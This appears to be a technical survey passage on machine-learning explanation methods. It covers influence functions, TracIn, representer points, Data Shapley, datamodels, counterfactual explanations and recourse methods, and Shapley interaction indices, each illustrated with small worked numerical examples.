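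With only 40 training images, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.15, so small differences in the table mean little, but the decline from the smallest network to the largest is clear. Weight decay did not always help. For the CIFAR-10 test image with the highest loss, VGG13's correlation was 0.73 without weight decay and 0.63 with it. For the small convolutional network, the correlation also fell considerably when Basu and colleagues replaced the most influential training images with others around the 30th percentile of influence.

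On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, correlations were below 0.15. The retraining results were also unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more passes through the data without removing any images, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679. A change of that size can hide the effect of removing a single image, so the low correlations aren't clear evidence against the estimates.

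In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth. This suggests that the decline from 0.82 to 0.56 was at least partly due to chance. However, unlike the original experiment, they retrained and scored only the last layer, and a non-significant result does not rule out an effect of size. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they too found that accuracy fell sharply in larger networks.

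Epifano and colleagues also criticise the tests used to validate influence estimates. In two of their examples, the rank correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was about 0.85, although the estimates matched closely apart from scale in one and did not match in the other. When they continued training an MNIST network without one image, the test loss fluctuated instead of settling, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum. They conclude that the fragility may lie in the validation procedure. This weakens the case against influence functions for large networks, but it is not evidence that they are accurate.

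### Five sources of mismatch

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the difference between an influence estimate and the result of leave-one-out retraining into five parts.

| Source | Leave-one-out retraining | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Starts from the network's initial parameters | Starts from the trained model |
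| Proximity gap | Lets the parameters move freely | Uses damping, which penalises distance from the trained parameters |
| Non-convergence gap | Also improves the fit to the remaining examples | Treats an unfinished model as if training had converged |
| Linearisation error | Uses the actual loss and network | Approximates their response with a straight line |
| Solver error | Needs no Hessian | Approximates *H*⁻¹*v* |

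The warm start matters because a network's loss has many minima, so the result depends on where training starts. If the loss had a single minimum, as in logistic regression with weight decay, every starting point would lead to it.

The ten incomes show the effect of stopping early. Suppose training stops when the model predicts 45 instead of 50. If we remove one of the people who earn 40 and train to convergence, the prediction rises to 51.1, a change of 6.1. If we remove the person who earns 140 instead, it falls to 40, a change of 5. The first person appears to matter more, but 5 of the 6.1 comes from finishing the training. Measured from the finished model's prediction of 50, the changes are 1.1 and 10.

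Bae and colleagues call the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence parts "gaps" because each changes the quantity to be estimated. Starting from the trained model, for example, defines a different experiment with its own correct result. Linearisation and the solver introduce errors into the estimate itself. In tests ranging from regression to a small language model, the three gaps accounted for most of the mismatch.

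The quantity that remains after accepting the three gaps is the proximal Bregman response function. If θˢ stands for the trained parameters, finished or not, it is the θ that minimises

(1/*N*) Σᵢ *D*(*f*(θ, *x*ᵢ), *f*(θˢ, *x*ᵢ)) − ε*L*(*f*(θ, *x*), *t*) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first term keeps the new model's predictions on the *N* training examples close to the old ones. *D*, the Bregman divergence, measures the difference between the old and new predictions, and is half the squared difference when the loss is half the squared error. The second term raises the loss on the example in question, which has input *x* and correct answer *t*. Setting ε to 1/*N* corresponds to removing that example. The last term keeps the parameters near their old values.

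Applied to the unfinished income model without the last term, this moves the prediction by 0.6 for a person who earns 40 and by 10.6 for the person who earns 140. These changes are close to the 1.1 and 10 from the finished model.

On MNIST, influence estimates for five types of network had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with this quantity, but −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining from the initial parameters. For LeNet, however, the rank correlation with this quantity was only 0.52. Bae and colleagues deleted random examples, while Koh and Liang and Basu and colleagues chose the most influential ones. Deleting a random example usually has little effect, so noise may explain part of the low correlations with retraining.

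### Do users want this quantity?

Someone looking for mislabelled data needs to know which examples most influence the existing model. The proximal Bregman response function measures something close to that, and Bae and colleagues report that it can identify mislabelled examples. But a loan applicant can't use it to find out whether the lender would have approved the loan if one particular defaulter had never been in its records. Training without that person's data might have led to a different minimum, and the function is designed to stay near the current one.

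It also depends on λ, and most users have no particular reason to choose one value over another. A larger λ makes the influence estimate more accurate by reducing the linearisation and solver errors, but it moves the quantity being estimated further from the effect of retraining.

The function is still useful for checking whether an influence calculation is correct, because a researcher can compute it with ordinary training steps, without a Hessian. But a high correlation between the two shows only that the calculation approximates this function, which Bae and colleagues derived from the influence formula. It does not show whether the function matters to the user.

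### Following the training run

Other methods avoid the inverse Hessian. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues propose TracIn in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). TracIn credits each training example with the reduction in test loss that occurs whenever training uses it. Suppose a model predicts a single number, starting from 0, with half the squared error as its loss and a step size of 0.5. The test value is 3, so the test loss starts at 4.5. Training on an example with the value 2 moves the prediction to 1 and lowers the test loss by 2.5. Training on an example with the value 4 then moves the prediction to 2.5 and lowers the test loss by 1.875. The two credits add up to the total reduction in test loss, from 4.5 to 0.125.

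If training uses the 4 first, that example gets a credit of 4 and the other gets none, because the prediction has already reached 2. TracIn divides credit among examples for what happened in one training run, and doesn't estimate what would have happened if an example had been left out.

Recording every step takes too much storage, so the practical version uses checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

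TracIn(*z*, *z*′) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇*L*(*z*, θₖ) · ∇*L*(*z*′, θₖ),

where ηₖ is the step size and θₖ the parameters at checkpoint *k*. An example scores highly if a training step on it would also lower the test loss. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) lists the compromises in this version, which replaces loss differences with gradients, single examples with batches, and all training steps with a few checkpoints. The gradients seem to be a minor compromise. On MNIST, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the gradient approximation and the actual change in test loss at each step.

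In one test of TracIn, 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images were given wrong labels, and all images were ranked by their influence on their own loss. A mislabelled image should rank highly, because little else in the data supports its label. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for two other methods, influence functions and representer points. All three methods used only the network's last layer. The test shows that TracIn can find wrong labels, but not that it correctly identifies the training examples that influenced a given prediction.

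Unusual training examples can distort influence scores. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) cites a finding that some outliers have very large gradients, which leads TracIn to overestimate their influence. Pruthi and colleagues omitted misclassified training examples from some of their lists because the same ones scored highly for many test examples.

### Splitting a prediction among training examples

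Representer points come from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. Let **f**ᵢ be the list of numbers that a network's last layer receives for training example *i*, and **f**ₜ the same for a test example. If training uses weight decay of strength λ on the last layer and reaches a point where the gradient is zero, the layer's output for the test example is exactly

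Σᵢ αᵢ **f**ᵢᵀ**f**ₜ, with αᵢ = −(1/(2λ*n*)) × (slope of the loss on example *i* with respect to the layer's output).

At a stationary point of the training loss, the pull of the weight decay balances the combined pull of the training examples, so the last layer's weights are a sum with one part for each example. A training example contributes a lot to a prediction if it resembles the test example in the last layer and the model still fits that training example imperfectly.

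With an existing network, Yeh and colleagues first adjust the last layer until the condition holds. For one CIFAR-10 network, this took less than a minute, and the sum had a correlation of almost 1 with the network's output. This correlation confirms the decomposition, but it does not test the effect of removing a training example, since that would change the values of α for the others and possibly the earlier layers. Pruthi and colleagues add that the adjusted network differs from the original, and that it is unclear how to trace influence through the earlier layers.

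### Retraining on many subsets

Leave-one-out retraining gives duplicates too little influence, as with the twins at x = 10 in the regression example. *Data Shapley* (2019) therefore rejects leave-one-out scores as an unfair way of valuing data and uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. As *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains, the players here are training examples and the winnings are the model's performance on test data. If *V*(*S*) is the performance after training on subset *S*, the value of example *i* is

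φᵢ = (1/*n*) Σ_S [*V*(*S* with *i*) − *V*(*S*)] / (number of subsets of the same size as *S*),

where *S* runs over all subsets without *i*. It is the average change in performance from adding *i*, with equal weight for every subset size. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) attributes part of the method's popularity to the fact that only this value satisfies a certain set of fairness conditions. One of the standard conditions is that the values add up to the total.

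We can apply the same rule to the fitted value at x = 10, keeping the other four points in place. The first twin added changes the value by 5.52 and the second changes it by 0.23, so we assign each twin the average, 2.875. Together, these add up to the full change of 5.75.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a training run for every subset of the examples, which means more than a million runs for only 20 examples, so in practice researchers approximate them. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) describes a more basic limitation. An example's value depends on the particular dataset, and can be different in another dataset from the same source.

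In 2020 Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang instead used random subsets of one fixed size. They trained many models on these subsets and, for each training example, compared the average results of the models trained with it and those trained without it. The same models can be used for every example, because each model is trained on some examples and not others. Hammoudeh and Lowd classify this method, like leave-one-out and Data Shapley, as retraining-based. If each twin is independently included in half the subsets, the average fitted value is 4.365 with a given twin and 7.24 without it. The difference is again 2.875, but with more than two examples the method generally gives different results from Data Shapley.

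Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced datamodels in 2022. Datamodels use such runs to predict the output of a model trained on any subset. They fit a linear function with one coefficient per training example, and the prediction is a constant plus the coefficients of the examples in the subset. For the twins, the best constant is 8.68 and each coefficient is −2.875. The predictions are 8.68 with neither twin, 5.80 with one and 2.93 with both, while the actual values are 10, 4.48 and 4.25. Every prediction is off by 1.32 because a linear function can't capture the interaction between the twins.

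The linear datamodeling score uses this to test any attribution method. A tester retrains the model on new random subsets of the training data and records its output for a test example. For each subset, the sum of the method's scores for the training examples in that subset is its prediction of the output. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the recorded outputs, usually averaged over many test examples.

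The linear datamodeling score uses only ranks, so it can be perfect even when the predicted effects are the wrong size. The datamodel for the twins and the influence function both put the subsets in the right order and score 1, although the influence function greatly underestimates the effect of deleting both twins.

### Noise in the ground truth

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models if they start from different random parameters or use the examples in a different order. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the random seed, the number that fixes these choices, can significantly affect an example's influence. How this affects each method depends on the ground truth it uses.

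| Method | Ground truth | Effect of randomness in training |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Leave-one-out retraining or the proximal Bregman response function | Retraining noise can exceed the effect of one example. The response function avoids this but describes only one trained model. |
| TracIn | The reduction in test loss during one run | Another run gives different scores. |
| Representer points | The output of one trained network | The sum is exact for that network, but another run produces a different network. |
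| Data Shapley | The average change in performance over subsets of all sizes | Every measured change includes noise from two runs. |
| Subset retraining and datamodels | The average output of models trained on random subsets | Averaging reduces the noise, but halving it takes four times as many runs. |

Suppose removing an example raises the test loss by 0.001 on average, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. Measuring the effect with a standard error half its size would take about 80,000 pairs of runs. Removing half the data has a much larger effect, so random subsets make a more practical test than single deletions.

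Noise also limits the linear datamodeling score. If half the variance in the retrained models' outputs comes from the random seed, even a method that perfectly predicts each subset's average output will have a correlation of only about 0.71 with single runs. Averaging five runs per subset raises this limit to about 0.91 but takes five times as much training. A score of 0.6 can therefore be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how many runs the tester averaged.

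## Counterfactual explanations, 2017 to 2021

A refused loan applicant is more likely to ask why the answer was no instead of yes than to ask which past borrowers influenced the decision. In 1990 the philosopher Peter Lipton argued that many explanations answer contrastive questions such as "why no instead of yes?", and that a good answer cites a difference between what happened and the alternative. In a 2019 review of social science research, Tim Miller concluded that people usually explain events this way, and that they pick out one or two causes instead of listing them all. A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision is similarly short, naming a few features and the values that would have led to the other answer.

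### The legal question

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell came to the subject in 2017 from data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation was about to take effect, and lawyers disagreed about whether it gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice had not yet ruled on the question. The regulation mentions such an explanation only once, in a non-binding recital. Its binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", which *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* interprets as a general overview of the system rather than an explanation of a particular decision. Companies also had reasons to keep their models secret, and a network with millions of parameters is hard to explain to anyone.

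Wachter and colleagues argue that an explanation need not describe the model to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future. For example, a lender might tell a refused applicant that their income was recorded as £30,000 and that they would have received the loan with £45,000. If the applicant earns £45,000, the lender used wrong data and the applicant can contest the refusal. Otherwise, the applicant knows what income to aim for.

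The philosophical model for counterfactual explanations is David Lewis's 1973 theory of counterfactuals. According to the lecture slides *Counterfactual Explanations*, "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true if Q holds in the worlds most similar to ours in which S holds. Turning this into a calculation requires replacing similarity between worlds with a distance between inputs.

### The search for the closest input

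Wachter and colleagues look for a changed input *x*′ that solves

min over *x*′, max over λ, of λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

Here *x* is the person's actual input, *f* is the model with its parameters fixed, *y*′ is the desired prediction and *d* is the distance. The first term penalises missing the desired prediction, with weight λ. Because λ can grow without limit, the penalty for any miss can outweigh any distance, so the solution is the closest input that gives exactly the desired prediction. In practice, the search finds the best *x*′ for a small λ, raises λ, and repeats until the prediction is close enough.

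The loan rule from the beginning approves an applicant when 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 2 is at least 0. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. If *d* is the sum of the changes and the desired score is 0, the search lowers only the debt. With λ = 10 it stops at a debt of 6.25 and a score of −0.25, and with λ = 100 at a debt of 5.125 and a score of −0.025. As λ grows, the debt approaches 5 without reaching it, so the applicant would still be just short of approval. Setting the desired score slightly above 0 avoids this.

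The objective has the same form as the one Szegedy and colleagues used to find adversarial images. Wachter and colleagues minimise it with a standard gradient-based training algorithm, starting from several random inputs because the search can stop at a local minimum. The person who receives the explanation doesn't need to see inside the model, but whoever computes it needs the model's gradients or must use a slower search that makes many predictions.

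### How the distance chooses the explanation

The suggested distance divides the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) and adds up the results:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ.

To find the MAD of the incomes 20, 30, 40, 50 and 100, we take their median, 40, and then the median of their distances from it (20, 10, 0, 10 and 60), which is 10. A change of 10 in income then counts as 1. A change of a given size counts for less in a feature that varies widely among borrowers, and a single very rich borrower has little effect on the scale.

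The table compares three ways for the applicant to reach a score of 0. The last column assumes a MAD of 10 for income and 4 for debt.

| New values | Features changed | Sum of changes | Straight-line distance | Sum of changes divided by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40, debt 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Income 30, debt 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Income 32, debt 6 | 2 | 6 | 4.47 | 1.20 |

Under the sum of changes, the applicant should pay off 5 of debt. Under the scaled sum, they should earn 10 more, and under straight-line distance, they should do a little of both. If distance is the number of features changed, the first two options tie. The applicant and the model are the same in every case, so the explanation depends partly on the choice of distance.

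Sums favour changes to a single feature because each further unit of change adds the same amount to the distance. The total is smallest when the whole change goes into the feature that raises the score most per unit of distance. Straight-line distance squares the changes, so one large change adds more than several small ones with the same total, and the smallest distance comes from spreading the change over all features in proportion to their coefficients. Wachter and colleagues prefer the sum because an explanation that changes one or two features is easier to understand.

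### Law school grades and diabetes

Wachter and colleagues demonstrated the method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), entrance exam (LSAT) score and race. They asked what would have to change for a student to get an average predicted grade. Race was coded as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search at first treated it as a continuous number and returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They then ran the search twice, with race fixed at each permitted value, and kept the answer closer to the student's original data. The table shows the results for two students with below-average predictions.

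| Distance | White student with GPA 2.7 and LSAT 18.3 | Black student with GPA 2.4 and LSAT 28.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared changes, unscaled | GPA 8.4, LSAT 20.6 | GPA 4.8, LSAT 29.4, white |
| Squared changes, scaled by the features' spread | GPA 2.9, LSAT 34.1 | GPA 2.6, LSAT 35.7, white |
| Sum of changes divided by MAD | LSAT 34.9 | LSAT 35.8, white |

Using the unscaled distance changes the GPA most, because GPAs span only a few points while exam scores span dozens, and it produces impossible GPAs. The scaled sum gives a one-sentence explanation for the first student: with an LSAT score of 34.9, the predicted grade would have been average.

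The explanation for the black student shows that the prediction depends on race, which gives grounds to contest it. The explanations for white students never changed their race, although the network was the same. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that an explanation that doesn't change a protected feature isn't evidence that the feature had no effect.

Their other example is a network that scores the diabetes risk of women of Pima heritage from eight features. For each woman, they searched for feature values that would put her risk score at 0.5. For one woman, these were a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. This search kept every feature within the range seen in the training data, which rules out values like a GPA of 8.4 but still allows unrealistic combinations.

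### Several answers instead of one

The closest counterfactual may require a change that an applicant can't make, such as paying off debt. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) proposes DiCE, a method that searches for a set of counterfactuals at once. It minimises the average gap between the model's predictions and the desired outcome, plus the average distance from the original input, minus a reward for diversity. The reward is the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + distance between counterfactuals *i* and *j*).

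For two counterfactuals, the reward is 1 − 1/(1 + distance)², so identical suggestions get 0. Incomes of 40 and 41 are 1 apart and get 0.75, while "income 40" and "debt 5" are 15 apart by the sum of changes and get 0.996. DiCE also replaces the squared miss with a loss that falls to zero once the prediction is safely on the desired side. The squared miss would penalize the prediction until it reached a target such as 1, which takes larger changes than the person needs. DiCE requires gradients.

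For an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a high-school education, Mothilal and colleagues list four altered profiles for which a model would predict an income above $50,000. In one, she is 34, self-employed and has a doctorate. Another describes a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. Their method, DiCE, can keep chosen features fixed, but someone has to list them.

DiCE requires weights for distance and diversity, and there is no obvious way to choose them. In 2020, Susanne Dandl and colleagues addressed this problem with multi-objective counterfactuals (MOC), which keeps four goals separate: reaching the desired prediction, staying close to the original input, changing few features, and staying close to the training data. A genetic algorithm repeatedly combines and alters candidate inputs. It keeps a candidate unless another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least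 one.

If MOC compared the three changes in the loan table only by the number of features changed and straight-line distance, it would drop "income 40", because "debt 5" also changes one feature and is nearer. It would keep "income 32, debt 6", which changes two features but is nearer still. MOC would then return two suggestions, without "income 40", which may be the only change this applicant can make.

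MOC needs only predictions and training data, so it works with any kind of model. In an example from the slides *Methods & Discussion of CEs*, a model gave a bank customer a 34% chance of being a good risk, and MOC found 69 ways to raise this to at least 50%. All of them shortened the loan, and many also reduced the amount. Nobody can weigh 69 suggestions, so although MOC makes the choice among them easier to see, someone still has to make it.

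### Staying close to real cases

The closest input on the other side of the decision boundary may not resemble any actual person. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons to avoid using such inputs as advice. The advice may be impossible to follow, and models are less reliable where they had little training data, so an applicant who follows it could get the loan and then default.

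One simple remedy is to return the most similar actual case with the desired prediction. A software tool called What-If does this, according to *counterfactuals* (Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2025). The result is realistic but may differ from the applicant in many features. The NICE method starts from a similar case that the model classified correctly and copies its values to the applicant one at a time until the prediction changes. Suppose the most similar approved borrower has an income of 38 and a debt of 4. Copying only the income gives a score of −0.2, which is too low for approval. Copying only the debt gives 0.2, so NICE can stop and suggest a debt of 4.

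FACE also checks whether a route leads from the applicant to the suggested input. It links training cases that are close together and gives each link a weight, which is its length multiplied by a number that is larger where data are sparse, such as the negative logarithm of the estimated density. A route of length 5 through a region with a density of 0.01 has a weight of 5 × 4.6 = 23. A detour of length 10 through a region with a density of 0.5 has a weight of 10 × 0.69 = 6.9, so FACE chooses the detour. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the route with the lowest total weight to any case that has the desired prediction with enough confidence. Users can forbid links, such as those that lower a person's age.

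Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE on an artificial two-dimensional dataset and on two handwritten zeros, which it turned into eights through a series of intermediate digits. On the artificial data, FACE found no counterfactual when the limits on which points to link were strict, and a bad one when they were loose. The researchers left tests on data about real change over time for later. Those tests matter because a dense region shows only that many people have the intermediate profiles, not that anyone has moved from one to the next.

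### Changes that a person can make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features they can control. A person can't change their age at will, for example, and can gain a doctorate but not lose one. The method lists the permitted changes for each feature and assigns each change a cost. An integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number choices, then selects at most one change per feature so that the score passes the threshold at the lowest total cost.

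The solver finds the easiest permitted change or proves that none exists, and took less than 0.1 seconds per person in the paper's experiments. For example, an applicant with an income of 10 and no debt has a score of −1 under the loan rule. If the permitted changes raise income by at most 5, the best possible score is −0.5, and the applicant has no recourse. This guarantee requires a linear model with known coefficients.

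A lender can also use this method to check a model before using it. Ustun and colleagues measure the difficulty of a change by how many percentiles a person must move in the feature that moves furthest. On data about 30,000 credit card customers, they trained models with a penalty that pushes coefficients towards zero. Raising the penalty hardly affected test error, but it raised the median difficulty from 20 to 39 percentiles and left some people without recourse. The cause was a feature that recorded whether someone had *ever* defaulted. Replacing it with one that records recent defaults would let people recover.

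In another experiment, they left people under 35 out of the training data. The median young adult then had to move 66 percentiles to get approved, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone.

A permitted change can be bad advice. One of their lists for a 28-year-old includes raising the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from 0 to 1. The person could do this, and the change follows from the model's coefficients, but no lender would recommend it.

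### Guarantees from a logic solver

Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues extended guarantees to non-linear models in 2020 with a method called MACE. It translates the model, the distance and any restrictions on the features into logical formulas. A solver then either finds values that satisfy all the formulas or proves that there are none. For the loan applicant, the solver finds an approved input within a summed distance of 8, proves that there is none within 4, and finds one within 6. Repeatedly halving the interval in this way gives the smallest distance to an approved input, 5, to any precision we choose.

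MACE needs the complete model, despite having "model-agnostic" in its name, because it must turn every tree or neuron into part of a formula. Given the NP-completeness result of Barceló and colleagues, it suits trees and small networks better than large networks. Dandl and colleagues say the published code is meant only for reproducing the original experiments and handles only certain datasets and models.

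| Method | Problem it addresses | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| DiCE | The only suggestion may be useless to the person | Gradients |
| MOC | Weights between goals are arbitrary | Predictions and training data |
| What-If, NICE | The suggested input may be unrealistic | Predictions and training data |
| FACE | No realistic route may lead to the suggested input | Predictions and training data |
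| Integer programming | The person may be unable to make the change | Coefficients of a linear model |
| MACE | The search may miss the closest input | The complete model |

### When one change causes another

All these methods can miss side effects, like the car loan that cancelled out the benefit of a better-paid job in the earlier example. Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera therefore proposed searching for the easiest action instead of the nearest input.

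Suppose our applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 would use three quarters of any extra income to pay off debt. In a structural causal model, debt = *u* − 0.75 × income, where *u* stands for everything else that affects this person's debt. The calculation has three steps:

1. Recover *u* from the applicant's actual values, which gives 10 + 22.5 = 32.5.
2. Set income to a new value, such as 34.
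3. Recompute debt from the equation, which gives 32.5 − 25.5 = 7.

The score is now 3.4 − 1.4 − 2 = 0, so the applicant gets the loan by earning 4 more. The nearest input by summed changes is still a debt of 5 with the same income, at a distance of 5. The new input is 7 away (4 in income and 3 in debt), but the applicant only has to change income, and the change in debt follows. If effort is proportional to the amount that a person changes directly, reaching the nearest input takes 5 units of effort and the easiest action takes 4.

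If the equation is wrong, the advice is wrong too. For example, an applicant who keeps the extra income would score only −0.6 at an income of 34. Lenders rarely know such equations for each customer and generally can't infer them from training data alone.

Wachter and colleagues anticipate the objection that their method ignores causes, and reply that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public, and that people can use counterfactuals to check their data for errors without a causal model. This is a good defence for understanding and contesting a decision, because the counterfactual is true of the model whatever the real causes are, but it doesn't work for advice about the future. Dandl and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals that ignore causal relations are in general unsuitable for recourse, though they may hint at a useful direction.

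Mothilal and colleagues use a simpler safeguard that requires knowing only the direction of an effect. Two of their rules are that nobody can gain a degree without getting older and that nobody can lose a degree. More than a third of the DiCE suggestions that changed a person's education broke one of these rules, mostly by adding a degree at the same age. The researchers filter out such suggestions afterwards, which is easy but can leave a person with few suggestions or none.

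### Comparing the methods

Dandl and colleagues give formulas for the usual measures. Validity is zero if the prediction falls in the desired range and otherwise the distance from the prediction to that range. Proximity is the Gower distance, which divides each numerical change by the feature's range, counts any change of category as 1, and averages over all features. Sparsity is the number of features changed. Plausibility is the distance to the nearest training cases. If incomes span 200 and debts span 50, the proximity of "debt 5" is (0 + 5/50)/2 = 0.05 and that of "income 40" is 0.025, so "income 40" would be closer, again reversing the order given by the unscaled sum. A method does well on proximity partly because it minimises a similar distance.

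Mothilal and colleagues compared DiCE with simpler searches on four datasets about income, loans, credit risk and bail, using 500 test cases and up to ten counterfactuals per case. Nearly 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct. On the bail data, most of the ten counterfactuals from the next best method, which restarts the search from random points, were duplicates or invalid. On one of the loan datasets, DiCE's counterfactuals were up to eleven times as diverse in their numerical features as the other searches' counterfactuals. They were also further from the original input. For linear models, DiCE also found more valid counterfactuals than an integer-programming method for diverse sets, which never found more than four on the bail data.

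The validity figures partly measure diversity, because duplicates count as failures. When asked for a single counterfactual, the simpler searches also gave valid ones. The comparison doesn't measure plausibility. This matters because a suggestion that nobody could follow can still be valid, close and different from the others, as the impossible degrees show.

Mothilal and colleagues also tested how much a few counterfactuals reveal about the model's behavior near the original input. They gave each new input the class of whichever was nearest, the original input or a counterfactual, and compared the results with the model's predictions. On the income data, four counterfactuals gave an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is best) of 0.44 for inputs very close to the original. LIME, a method that fits a linear model to predictions around one input, scored 0.19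 despite using 5,000 samples. The simple classifier stands in for a person reading the explanations, and the authors acknowledge that only a study with people could settle whether the explanations help.

A method may take too long or need too much memory to be usable, however well it scores on these measures. The version of FACE in CARLA, a software library for comparing counterfactual methods, stores a number for every pair of training cases, which comes to 900 million numbers for 30,000 borrowers. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) therefore ran FACE on only a sample of the data, which removes some of the real cases that FACE's routes depend on.

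## Feature interactions in single predictions, 2018 to 2026

A counterfactual explanation may change several features at once without showing how much each change contributed, or whether the changes work only together. For example, the house-price model predicts 150,000 for a small house in a bad location and 400,000 for a big house in a good one, but these predictions don't show how much of the extra 250,000 is due to the location. The H-statistic doesn't show this either, because it summarises many cases instead of explaining one. The Shapley value, the rule that Data Shapley applies to training examples, is a common way to divide the difference between the features, but it doesn't show their interaction. Several newer scores do, but they give different results once three or more features act together.

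### Dividing a prediction among its features

To apply the Shapley value to one prediction, we choose a baseline input for comparison. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's prediction when the features in group *S* have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. As with training examples, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in *v* from adding it, over all orders in which the features can be added.

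The baseline is the small house in a bad location, and amounts are in thousands. A good location adds 50 if it comes first and 150 if it comes after size, so its Shapley value is the average, 100. Size adds 100 if it comes first and 200 if it comes after location, so its value is 150. The two values sum to 250, the full difference between the baseline and the bigger house in a good location.

A second model starts at 150 and adds 100 for a good location and 150 for a big house. It has no interaction, yet the Shapley values for this house are the same as in the first model. The two models differ on other houses. For a small house in a good location, the first predicts 200 and the second 250.

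Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, describe what happens in terms of "pots". In the first model, location contributes 50 by itself, size contributes 100 by itself, and a pot of 100 requires both. The Shapley value divides every pot equally among the features in it. The size of a pot, also known as its Harsanyi dividend or Möbius coefficient, is

*m*(*S*) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} *v*(*T*),

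which is the change from the baseline that remains after subtracting the pots of all smaller groups.

Dividing a joint effect equally between features ignores how it builds up. For *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂², with *x*₁ = 2, *x*₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both, the joint effect is 18, and the Shapley value assigns 9 of it to each feature. Belahcen and Mussard divide each feature's change into small steps and treat every step as a separate player. With more steps, the shares approach 6 for *x*₁ and 12 for *x*₂, because *x*₂ is squared. On a German credit dataset, dividing joint effects this way changed the ranking of the features in 12.3% of cases. The method makes most sense for features that can change gradually. Categories have no intermediate values, so for them the method interpolates between the predictions at the two ends of the change.

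### A score for each pair

We can keep the joint effect separate by measuring how much the effect of feature *i* changes when feature *j* is also present. This is the discrete derivative:

Δᵢⱼ*v*(*T*) = *v*(*T* with *i* and *j*) − *v*(*T* with *i*) − *v*(*T* with *j*) + *v*(*T*).

For the house it is 400 − 200 − 250 + 150 = 100. If there are other features, the result depends on the group *T* of those already present. The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens published in 1999, averages over all groups without *i* and *j*. For *n* features,

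*I*ᵢⱼ = Σ_T [ |*T*|! (*n* − |*T*| − 2)! / (*n* − 1)! ] × Δᵢⱼ*v*(*T*).

As in the Shapley value, every group size has the same total weight.

SHAP, a widely used method from 2017, explains predictions with Shapley values. SHAP interaction values split each feature's Shapley value into a main effect and half of each of its pairwise interactions. The 100 for location becomes a main effect of 50 plus 50 from its interaction with size, and the 150 for size becomes a main effect of 100 plus the other 50 from that interaction.

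For most models, an exact calculation requires *v*(*S*) for every group, but Scott Lundberg and colleagues showed in 2020 that tree ensembles allow a shortcut. When the house and the baseline take different branches at a question in a tree, the route depends on whether the feature tested there is present. A leaf, the end of a route, is therefore reached by exactly those groups that contain certain features and lack certain others. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for each leaf's contribution to a wide range of interaction indices, so a program only has to add up these contributions. In the house example, the leaves with 400 and 150 count positively and those with 200 and 250 negatively. Two features that never appear on the same route have an interaction of zero.

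### Three features at once

Suppose the model adds another 60 if a big house in a good location also has a garden, and a garden has no other effect. The baseline house has no garden. If we report scores only for single features and pairs, we have to assign this three-way effect to those scores. The table shows how four indices distribute the 60.

| Index | Score of each feature | Score of each pair | Sum of all six scores |
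|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 20 | 30 | 150 |
| *n*-Shapley values | −10 | 30 | 60 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Faith-Shap | −10 | 30 | 60 |

All four methods treat interchangeable features alike and assign zero to a feature that never affects the prediction. The Shapley interaction index scores each pair by its average discrete derivative, which has a simple meaning, but it does not satisfy efficiency, the requirement that the scores add up to the total.

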